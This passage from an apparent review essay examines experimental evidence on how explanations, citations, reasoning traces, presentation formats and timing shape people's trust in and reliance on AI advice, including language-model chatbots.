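Language models produce written explanations for almost any answer, and many chatbots also link to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine. When they reached the right answer anyway, they had often checked a source. One participant accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong. Participants also became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

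The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is published beforehand) with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which got half of them wrong. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Participants did not learn which answers were right.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
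|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as this view predicts if sources make answers easier to check. But adding explanations to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers most of the way back to its level with neither. Average accuracy was 44.5% with neither, 47.7% with explanations, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both. Even the highest of these is barely above the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

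Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. A contradiction like this is very easy to check with simple arithmetic. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. However, the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

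Participants opened a source only about a quarter of the time when they could. Of the 308, 189 never opened one and 45 always did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who opened sources also spent about a minute longer on each question. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the accuracy gap could overstate the benefit of clicking. Even after opening a source, people accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, so the chance of catching an error, as used in the inequality, was far below the handler's 90%.

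### Trust in citations that people do not open

If sources help because people can check them, irrelevant sources should be useless or even make people suspicious. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations that were relevant to the answer, and others saw citations taken at random from other people's questions.

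Citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised it no more than one did. Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it, but did so for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations. Those who looked trusted the answer less. Answers with random citations that people had checked were rated 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may have removed the undeserved trust that random citations added, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check it.

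*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), the largest experiment of this kind, found that people were even less sensitive to the quality of sources. In the experiment, 4,927 Americans read AI-generated answers to search questions on topics such as vaccines and immigration. Adding links made people trust the answers more, and broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. The links also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers. Both experiments measured self-reported trust, and neither shows whether people relied on wrong answers more often.

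People also tend not to check AI answers outside these experiments. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked about 12% of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate of any chatbot tested. A survey in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) found that 52% of respondents never or rarely clicked the sources in a workplace AI tool. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that people clicked a source in Google's AI summaries on 1% of visits. Not checking may sometimes be sensible, because a person looking up a mountain's height for a quiz loses little if the answer is wrong.

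But people do not seem to weigh each case separately. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six questions, a chatbot that was wrong on half of them and a button that opened a web search. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some participants checked almost everything and others checked nothing, and their trust in chatbots predicted whether they checked better than anything about the particular answer did. This fits the inequality in one respect, since people who expect few errors have less reason to check. However, participants answered the questionnaire on trust after the task, so low trust could have led them to check, but finding errors could also have lowered their trust.

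Consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy in that experiment, but searching the web did not. The researchers had chosen questions with confusing search results, so a search could easily lead people to the same wrong answer. Making advice easier to check helps little if the check seldom catches errors.

Designers could instead help people decide which answers to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one way of displaying a language model's uncertainty led people to click links for 20.4% of wrong answers and 11.8% of correct ones. Without an uncertainty display, people checked correct and wrong answers at similar rates. Designers could also make checking even easier by quoting the relevant passage beside the answer, as people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested.

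### When no cheap check exists

For many decisions, no explanation can make the AI's advice easy to check. A judge cannot verify a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, however clearly the AI explains it, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not happened yet. Suspected insurance fraud is often hard to verify too. If the AI explains that a policy began nine days before the accident, a claims handler can confirm the date, but only an investigation can establish whether the customer lied.

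An explanation can still reveal an obvious fault. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But as Fok and Weld point out, AI systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons, and a correct answer sometimes comes with a bad explanation. So a doctor who spots the misplaced highlight still has to read the scan herself to learn whether the patient has cancer.

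When people can't check an AI's advice, the usual measure of overreliance can be misleading. Suppose a bank officer follows the AI's advice to reject two applicants with identical records, and only the first would have repaid the loan. The measure counts the first rejection as overreliance and the second as good judgement, although she had no way to tell the applicants apart. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by what a person could reasonably expect when making the decision.

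In some tasks, people can check only part of an answer. If the maze task were to find the closest exit, a highlighted path to one exit would prove that the route exists but not that it is the shortest. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study with 23 people in its final round, included a similar problem in which participants had to find the best solution within a set of constraints. 47.8% of participants solved it correctly, compared with 95.2% for a simple percentage problem, and the share who believed their answer was right was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who were right. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it cannot show whether AI caused the overconfidence.

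The cost-benefit account is also hard to test when nobody has measured how much effort checking takes. Hunsicker and colleagues' charts of job applicants contained visible errors, yet people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores. A defender could reply that comparing the charts with the CVs took too much effort or that participants had too little to gain, but could say the same after almost any failure. To rule out that explanation, researchers would have to measure beforehand how much effort an explanation saves, for example by asking people to give up pay for it, as in the last maze study.

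## Whether the type of explanation changes reliance

Designers have to choose what kind of explanation to show, even when none would make the advice easy to check. Suppose the claims handler's employer replaces the tool's list of important inputs with a well-written paragraph that gives the same reasons, while the recommendations stay the same. The four views lead to different predictions about what she will do.

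| View | Prediction for the new paragraph |
|---|---|
| Explanations build trust and acceptance | If she understands it better than the list, she trusts the tool more and rejects less of its good advice |
| A system's record matters more | Her reliance barely changes, because the tool is right as often as before |
| Explanations make people accept wrong advice | If it is more convincing than the list, she follows more recommendations, including wrong ones |
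| Explanations help when they make advice easier to check | She catches more errors only if she can compare the paragraph with the file more easily than she could the list |

A rise in her trust ratings would fit both the first view and the third. Her accuracy could stay the same even if she accepts more of both good and bad advice. Few experiments comparing types of explanation measure trust, reliance and accuracy together, so two experiments can reach different conclusions without contradicting each other.

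### Accuracy with different types

The broadest evidence is about accuracy. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people chose between fixed answers ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). Its only outcome was the share of decisions that people got right, so it does not measure trust or show how often people followed the AI.

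People who had AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit came from the advice. If scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, explanations added less than one point.

Haag then compared three types of explanation, each against AI advice alone.

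| Type | Gain in accuracy, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature importance produced a statistically significant gain, but the three estimates did not differ significantly from one another, so this does not show that it is the best type. The intervals for the other two are wide enough to include both a larger benefit and some harm. The analysis also pools results from many tasks, which could hide a real difference between the types or create a false one if, for example, researchers happened to test counterfactuals on harder tasks.

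Even the small average gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which depends, for example, on how researchers assigned people to groups and whom they excluded from the analysis. The gain over advice alone was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero.

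Haag suggests that the type of explanation matters less than how well it fits the task. A list of inputs may suit a handler who sorts routine claims quickly, while a counterfactual may suit one who has to tell a customer what would change the decision. In an experiment by Herm, which Haag cites, people classified medical images better and with less effort when they saw why the AI had chosen an answer than when they saw counterfactuals or an overview of the model. If fit matters, an average over many tasks would hide its effect. The idea is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

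### How often people follow the advice

In an early comparison of many types of explanation, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2022) found no effect on how often people followed a virtual assistant's suggestions. The 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about short passages. Seven groups each saw a different type of explanation, including feature importance, counterfactuals, similar cases and the probability of each answer, and an eighth group saw none.

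The type of explanation did affect people's opinions. Participants rated counterfactuals, similar cases and sentences naming the most relevant feature as more explainable than probabilities. Participants who gave higher ratings also trusted the assistant more and performed better, but this correlation does not show that better explanations caused either.

The lack of an effect on reliance is weak evidence that the explanation types are equivalent, because each group had only about 36 people. Participants also saw the correct answer and their running score after every question. If a visible record matters more than explanations, as the second view holds, this feedback would have reduced the explanations' influence.

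Types of explanation can also be too broad to compare. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a paper on predicting house prices, tested two kinds of counterfactual, one based on intervals of values and the other on single points. It reports that people who saw the interval version let the AI make the prediction more often than people who saw no explanation. Single-point counterfactuals and feature importance made no significant difference. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, the advantage of intervals disappeared. Letting the AI make the prediction is a clear form of reliance, but it is sensible only if the AI predicts better than the person.

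In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) varied the format of the explanation but not its content. They analysed data from 283 people who used a two-step workflow to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw the most important facts highlighted in the student's record, shown in a bar chart or described in text.

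Bar charts and text made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it. Highlighting had no significant effect. The results also depended on whether participants had experience with AI.

| Format and experience with AI | Switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience | 73.3% | 76.7% |
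| Text, experience | 36.9% | 51.1% |
| Bar chart, experience | 59.0% | 53.0% |

Spillner and colleagues call the first kind of switch "overtrust", although it is a behaviour, and a narrower one than overreliance.

When given text explanations, people without AI experience were almost as likely to follow the AI when it was wrong as when it was right. This fits the view that explanations persuade people to accept wrong advice. Text worked better for people with AI experience, who were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when it was right. But bar charts led these experienced people to switch slightly more often when the AI was wrong. These results don't show that either format is better for everyone.

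These percentages come from an exploratory analysis, and some rest on few decisions because the AI was wrong about only four students. The researchers tested highlighting in a first round with a simulated AI, and text and bar charts in a second round with a real model, so some of the difference between the rounds could come from the AI's suggestions.

Many participants also paid little attention to the explanations. Participants spent less than five seconds on them in 44.8% of cases, and 87% of those tested missed an instruction hidden in an explanation. They took about four times as long to make a final decision with a text explanation as with none. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. The format may therefore affect reliance partly by changing how long people consider the advice, but text also takes longer to read, so the extra time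 may not reflect more thought.

### Trust in robots and rosters

Some comparisons measure trust but not whether people follow advice. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested explanations of a robot that made pancakes and a drone that searched for missing people. BDI agents are programs that choose actions using beliefs, desires and intentions. A full explanation gives all the reasons for an action, while a contrastive one gives only the reasons for choosing it over a particular alternative.

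Winikoff illustrates the difference with an agent that uses its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including why the agent chose the kitchen over a shop. An explanation of why it used its own card instead of a colleague's needs only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one.

In the experiment, 104 people read descriptions of what the robot and the drone had done. Some saw full explanations, some contrastive ones and others none. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, significantly higher than with full explanations. But neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people given full explanations were less confident than people given none that the system had acted correctly.

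These results contradict a simple version of the first view, since more explanation did not mean more trust. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may lower trust. People preferred contrastive explanations in two situations and full ones in another two, and had no significant preference in the rest. In one situation where they preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. Participants may not have expected the robot to toss the pancake, and the contrastive explanation left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn.

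*Describe or Direct?* (O'Callahan, Sitters and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations that described a problem with ones that also directed people towards a solution. Twenty final-year medical imaging students worked through 20 staff rosters that broke rules about shifts and staffing. A language model described what was wrong with half of the rosters and suggested how to fix the other half.

| Result for each student | Descriptive | Prescriptive |
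|---|---|---|
| Median trust score | 3.36 | 3.62 |
| Median explanations generated per problem | 2.00 | 1.43 |
| Average failed solutions | 4.14 | 3.07 |

The differences in trust and in the number of explanations were statistically significant, but the differences in failed solutions and time spent were not. Students trusted the prescriptive explanations more, but those explanations also contain more help. The result therefore doesn't show that people trust the same advice more when it comes with a different explanation.

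Asking for fewer explanations does not necessarily mean relying more on the suggestions. Several students ignored suggestions that seemed wrong or unfair to a member of staff, and one used them only to find the part of the roster that needed attention. O'Callahan and colleagues did not include a group without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether either type of explanation raised trust.

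### Full reasoning traces and summaries

Designers can also choose whether a language model shows a full reasoning trace, a summary or only the answer. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in a preregistered experiment with 559 people. Participants answered ten logic questions in the style of a law school admission test and could discuss each one with an AI that got five of the ten right.

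| Average result | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of ten | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Questions participants thought they had answered correctly | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

Both the full trace and the summary raised trust, but neither improved accuracy. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is more reliable because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points with no detectable change in scores.

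The lower scores with full traces are harder to interpret. GPT-5 does not show its full trace, so the researchers used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They chose questions on which the two models performed equally well, but the models' reasoning may still have differed in clarity. Participants in this group also had to press a button to see the answer after the trace. The length of the trace, its quality or the button could each have contributed to the lower scores.

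Fernandes and colleagues did not report how often people followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, but participants described how they had used it. About 35% of those shown full traces said they had mainly taken answers from the AI, compared with 28% of those shown summaries. Some found the full traces too long, and one asked the AI to "dumb it down". These descriptions suggest that seeing more of the AI's reasoning did not lead more people to reason for themselves, although people may not describe their own behaviour accurately.

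All three groups overestimated their scores, and the group shown full traces did so the most. In a statistical model that included both trust and how interesting and exciting people found the AI, only interest and excitement predicted overestimation. A pleasant experience may therefore make people think they are doing well, but ratings of trust and of interest and excitement were closely related, and the researchers did not vary either one separately.

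### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* gives separate figures for correct and wrong AI answers. Participants, who had finished high school, each saw an AI's answers to eight difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were correct, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

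Besides reasoning traces and summaries, the researchers tested two kinds of explanation that a language model wrote after the answer. The first kind gave arguments that the answer was correct, and the second gave arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted a correct answer | Accepted a wrong answer | Judged the answer correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
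| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Traces increased acceptance only of correct answers. People accepted wrong answers as often as they did with no explanation. The paper concludes that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but that conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, which increased acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. Arguments for and against reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, as one would expect if people need reasons to doubt an answer as well as reasons to believe it.

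Traces may have helped because participants took the unconvincing ones as a warning about the answer. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful, but only 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Their judgements were correct more often when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7%) than when they found it helpful (55.8%). They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, so they had fewer such warnings.

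The differences are uncertain because each group had only 25 people. People shown arguments for and against accepted wrong answers seven points less often, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so this drop could easily be due to chance. People shown full traces accepted correct answers about 15 points more often. This increase is less likely to be due to chance, but a larger experiment would need to confirm it.

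In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be chance. A direct test found no significant difference between the two effects, so the results don't establish that explanations affected only the use of correct advice. The explanations may have made people slightly more willing to follow any advice.

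### Finding mistakes in the reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for organising a model's reasoning in a study with 50 people. The problems included arithmetic, factual questions and logic. GPT-5 reached the correct answer in every format, but the researchers inserted a mistake into some of the reasoning and asked participants to find it.

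| Format | Preferred it overall | Found the inserted mistake | Saw a mistake in correct reasoning | How far they would rely on it, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
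| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |

Participants found mistakes most often in plain step-by-step reasoning, and raised the fewest false alarms about it. The format with a plan was slightly more popular, but participants found mistakes in it much less often. A plan can make reasoning look organised without making the individual steps easier to check.

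The preference for plans was only 13 people to 11, though. Each participant looked for mistakes in each format once, so the differences in false alarms also reflect only a few responses. The mix of problems varied too, because the researchers inserted mistakes into the factual questions for only two of the formats. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 graduate students understood reasoning about equally well whether they saw it as a graph (82% comprehension), separate attempts with a vote (82%) or a debate (79%).

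The last column in the table shows how far participants said they would rely on the reasoning, but they did not use it to make a decision. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance on an AI correlated at .425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variance in behaviour. Lim and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about which formats people can check than about which ones they would follow.

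### Why the results disagree

The experiments on language models seem to conflict on whether full traces are better than summaries. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, participants answered fewer questions correctly with a full trace. In the false-trust experiment, people correctly judged slightly more answers with a full trace, although the difference could be due to chance.

The two groups had different tasks. Fernandes and colleagues asked people to solve logic questions, and a long trace may have distracted them from their own reasoning. In the false-trust experiment, people only had to judge an answer, usually to a problem they could not solve. With little knowledge of their own, they may have benefited more from any sign of confusion in the model's reasoning.

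The best type also depends on how accurate the AI is. The false-trust experiment used an AI that was right half the time, but many tools are right much more often. The earlier formula for the change in accuracy, a × g − (1 − a) × w, can estimate what each format would add at a different level of accuracy, where a is the AI's accuracy, g is the rise in acceptance of correct answers, and w is the rise in acceptance of wrong answers. For the one-sided argument, g is 74.0 − 60.4 = 13.6 points and w is 58.0 − 54.2 = 3.8 points.

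| Format | Gain in correct judgements if the AI is right 50% of the time | Gain if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 7.4 points | 13.2 points |
| Summary | 4.4 points | 5.4 points |
| Argument for the answer | 4.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Arguments for and against | 7.3 points | 7.3 points |

Arguments for and against work better than the one-sided argument when the AI is right half the time, but worse once it is right more than about 64% of the time. This calculation assumes that people would accept the same shares of correct and wrong answers from a more accurate AI, but they might learn to accept more of its answers whatever the format. Arguments for and against could also still work better above that threshold when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

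The effect of an explanation also depends on what users already know. In the false-trust experiment, people who said they knew the answer to a problem judged 80.0% of answers correctly without an explanation and 61.5% with arguments for and against. People who thought they could solve the problem given more time judged 47.4% correctly without an explanation and 64.0% with the arguments. The exact figures are unreliable because these groups were smaller, but the pattern is plausible, since someone who knows the answer has little use for an explanation and may find the opposing argument confusing. Spillner and colleagues found that experience with AI also changed the effects of text and bar charts.

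A format that makes checking easier can help only people who are able to check. Lim and colleagues' participants could compare each step with the one before it. In the false-trust experiment, the researchers deliberately chose problems that most participants lacked the knowledge to verify. Arguments against an answer might still help by making people less certain, even if they don't help people find the error.

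Small samples may account for many of the remaining disagreements. The largest gap between types in Haag's meta-analysis was 0.13 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Silva and colleagues' experiment had 36 people in each group, so the difference would have to be about 0.66 for the same chance of detection. Experiments this small will miss most realistic differences between types, and the differences they find will tend to be overestimates.

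### Differences found more than once

Several experiments have found that the type of explanation changes people's opinions without a matching change in their decisions. Silva and colleagues found differences in how explainable people considered each type, but not in how often they followed the advice. Fernandes and colleagues found that summaries raised trust but not accuracy. In the false-trust experiment, the type that people most often found helpful also led them to accept the most wrong answers.

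Some repeated evidence suggests that text misleads people more than a visual explanation with the same content. In the maze experiments, people followed more wrong suggestions when the explanation described a path in words than when it highlighted the path. Spillner and colleagues found that text was especially misleading for people without AI experience. But people with experience were misled more often by bar charts, so visual explanations are not better for everyone.

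People have also accepted fewer wrong answers when shown material that gives them a reason to doubt an answer. Sources and contradictions had this effect in Kim and colleagues' work with a fictional chatbot, as did arguments for and against in the false-trust experiment. The materials differ and the second result is uncertain, but both results fit the view that an explanation should help people notice when advice is wrong.

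The other differences have less support, because each comes from only one of the experiments described here. Contrastive explanations had an advantage over full ones in reported trust, as did prescriptive explanations over descriptive ones. Interval counterfactuals had an advantage over single-point ones in how often people let the AI decide. None of these results shows that people became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

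## Whether it matters when explanations are shown

Most of the experiments comparing types of explanation showed the explanation together with the recommendation. Designers can also use staged presentation, giving explanations at chosen moments or in parts. The timing affects which kind of trust an explanation can change. The claims handler might learn in training that her tool does badly on hail damage. At work, she might see a one-line reason beside each recommendation, with the full reasoning behind a button. After the tool sends an honest customer to an investigator, she might get an explanation of what went wrong.

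| Moment | What the handler sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first use | A talk on what the tool does well and badly | Initial trust, and how she interprets the first outcomes |
| With a recommendation | A reason at once, on request or after her own answer | Acceptance of that recommendation and, over many cases, learned trust |
| After an error or a change in trust | An account of the error, or extra reasons for or against the next recommendation | Learned trust, and acceptance of the next recommendation |

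### Before the first use

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether an introduction can prepare people to judge an AI. Their 418 participants, a sample chosen to represent the UK population, rated an AI that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. For each photograph, the AI gave a melanoma score, a reliability score and a picture highlighting the areas that had influenced it. All participants learned how to read this display, but the rest of the introduction differed between five groups:

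- One group saw no example predictions.
- One saw two predictions about which the AI was confident.
- One saw two predictions about which it was unsure.
- One saw a confident prediction and an unsure one.
- One saw the same mixture and also learned about a limitation: slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, although the lesion was the same.

Participants then rated 15 predictions from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy. They did not find out which predictions were right. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's actual performance, using six measures of performance.

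Disclosing the limitation was the only approach that reliably changed calibration, and it did so only for ratings of individual cases. Compared with seeing no examples, it significantly changed the calibration of trust in three of the six analyses. It did not reliably affect answers to a questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole. Ventura and colleagues had predicted that disclosing limitations would calibrate trust best, and they consider the prediction partly confirmed. Whether the examples were confident or unsure made no detectable difference.

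The cases people happened to see seemed to matter much more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and which set they saw explained about 31% of the variance in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated. The introduction explained only about another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the AI influenced people more than what they learned beforehand, which fits the view that a system's record matters more than its explanations.

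However, part of the 31% probably comes from how the researchers measured calibration. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of the cases in one set and 50% in another, and everyone rates their trust at 70 for both. The ratings are then 10 points from the AI's accuracy in the first set and 20 points in the second. The set would explain all of the variance in calibration even though nobody noticed the difference in accuracy. The sets explained 6.4% of the variance in the trust ratings themselves and the introduction explained another 5.4%, so the two look about equally important.

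Participants also did not become detectably better calibrated over the 15 cases. This result is weak evidence about learned trust, because people who never find out the outcomes have little to learn from.

### A short reason first and details on request

An explanation can also raise expectations that disappear once people use the system. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) studied a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of personal writing was. One version showed only a meter with the overall rating. The other also coloured each word as the person typed, to show how it affected the rating. Both used the same model, which added up the weights of individual words and was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

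Before using the program, 74 people watched both versions process meaningless Latin text. On average, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. They then used each version to write about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 37 preferred the coloured words and 37 preferred the meter alone, and their trust in the two versions did not differ significantly. This is fairly direct evidence that an explanation's initial advantage can disappear with use, because the same people judged both versions before and after using them. However, they were first asked about expected accuracy rather than trust.

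Participants' comments suggest why the advantage disappeared. Thirteen found the coloured words distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Others noticed words they thought the program had misjudged. One had used "isolated" to express the most negative thought in the text and could not forgive the program for marking it as unimportant. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the meter alone thought it took the whole context into account, but neither version did.

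In a second study, Springer and Whittaker observed 12 students using the program. Half saw the coloured words while writing, and half saw them only after finishing and pressing a button. Several students wanted to see only the few words that mattered most. Some objected that the program treated "I" as slightly negative, although earlier research had linked frequent use of the word to low mood. An explanation can therefore lower trust even when the system is right. Another student, who had already seen all the coloured words, asked about pressing the button again to get more detail.

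Springer and Whittaker used these findings to propose progressive disclosure, in which people start with very little explanation and ask for more as they need it. In their example, the program would reveal its reasons in stages:

1. At first, the person sees only the overall rating.
2. Pressing a button brings up a sentence saying that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the words.
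3. Pressing it again shows the few words that counted most.
4. Further presses show the remaining words, then how the researchers collected the data and how the model works.

The idea comes from software design, where hiding advanced controls helped beginners make fewer mistakes. It could satisfy both the students who wanted less detail and the one who wanted more, but Springer and Whittaker did not test the full sequence.

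A short explanation can hide errors. The meter seemed better to some people partly because it did not show which words the model had misjudged. A claims handler who reads only "unusual timing" will not discover that the tool is using a mistyped policy date unless she asks for more detail. People often do not ask. In Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment, participants opened a source only about a quarter of the time. People who trust a tool too much also see the least reason to look at the details.

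*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of explanation on request. Participants (68 people) checked six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, with answers from a language model. One group saw the model's reasoning immediately, another saw it after a short delay, and a third saw it only after pressing a button. The reasoning was sound for three questions and contained a mistake for the other three.

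| Average result | At once | After a delay | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the answer, from 1 to 5 | 3.92 | 3.91 | 4.03 |
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 5 | 3.70 | 3.83 | 3.74 |
| Answers accepted | 89% | 95% | 88% |
| Confidence in the decision, from 1 to 7 | 5.66 | 5.60 | 5.59 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but each group had only 22 or 23 people. With groups this small, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust in the answer only if the true difference was about 0.6 points. The results are compatible with on-request reasoning lowering this trust by 0.3 points or raising it by 0.5, compared with showing the reasoning at once. They are also compatible with a delay lowering acceptance by three percentage points or raising it by 15. Very large effects are therefore unlikely, but the effects could still be as large as the 0.22-point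 rise in trust that Fernandes and colleagues found for reasoning summaries.

Sun and colleagues suggest that people care less about how reasoning is presented than about whether it seems reliable. Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the model expressed certainty about its reasoning and 84% when it expressed doubt. Every participant saw both kinds of reasoning, which made these comparisons more sensitive than the comparison between formats, so the experiment could have missed a format effect of similar size. The researchers put mistakes only in the reasoning, not in the answers, so they could not test whether timing affects overreliance.

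### Answering before seeing the advice

Designers can also delay the recommendation itself. In a two-step workflow, the handler records her own answer from the file before the tool shows its recommendation and any explanation. In a one-step workflow, she sees everything at once.

There is good reason to expect less overreliance when people work in two steps, examining the case before they see the AI's explanation. A handler assessing a hail claim, for example, has to examine the photographs before an explanation can convince her that the claim looks normal. Having already checked them, she may notice at once that the recommendation conflicts with the rust she saw in the dents. Researchers call a technique that makes people think in this way a cognitive forcing function.

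*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs in which people answered first, waited for the recommendation or chose whether to see it. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who answered first relied less on wrong advice and reported less trust than people who saw the recommendation and an explanation together. In a 2022 experiment, veterinary radiologists who answered first were also less likely to agree with the AI.

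Spillner and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiment. The 298 people who completed it predicted which university students would drop out, as in the group's comparison of explanation formats. A simulated AI was again right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73%. About half of the participants used each workflow, and about half of each group also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction. Nobody learned the correct answers while making decisions. In the two-step groups, people's first answers were 67% correct, so the AI was only slightly more accurate.

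The two-step workflow increased overreliance, with and without explanations. The odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step workflow. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong recommendation in the one-step workflow would have about a 61% chance in the two-step workflow. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance, but their effect on self-reported trust depended on the workflow.

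| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Two steps | 3.20 | 3.34 |

With explanations, trust was 0.14 points higher in the two-step workflow and 0.16 points lower in the one-step workflow. These effects could each be due to chance, but the difference between them was statistically significant. If that difference holds up, it could help explain why experiments disagree about whether explanations raise trust. Someone who has already made a judgement may trust an explanation more because it repeats her own reasons. Spillner and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why participants who thought they knew enough about universities to do the task reported more trust in the two-step workflow. Those with less knowledge reported more trust in the one-step workflow.

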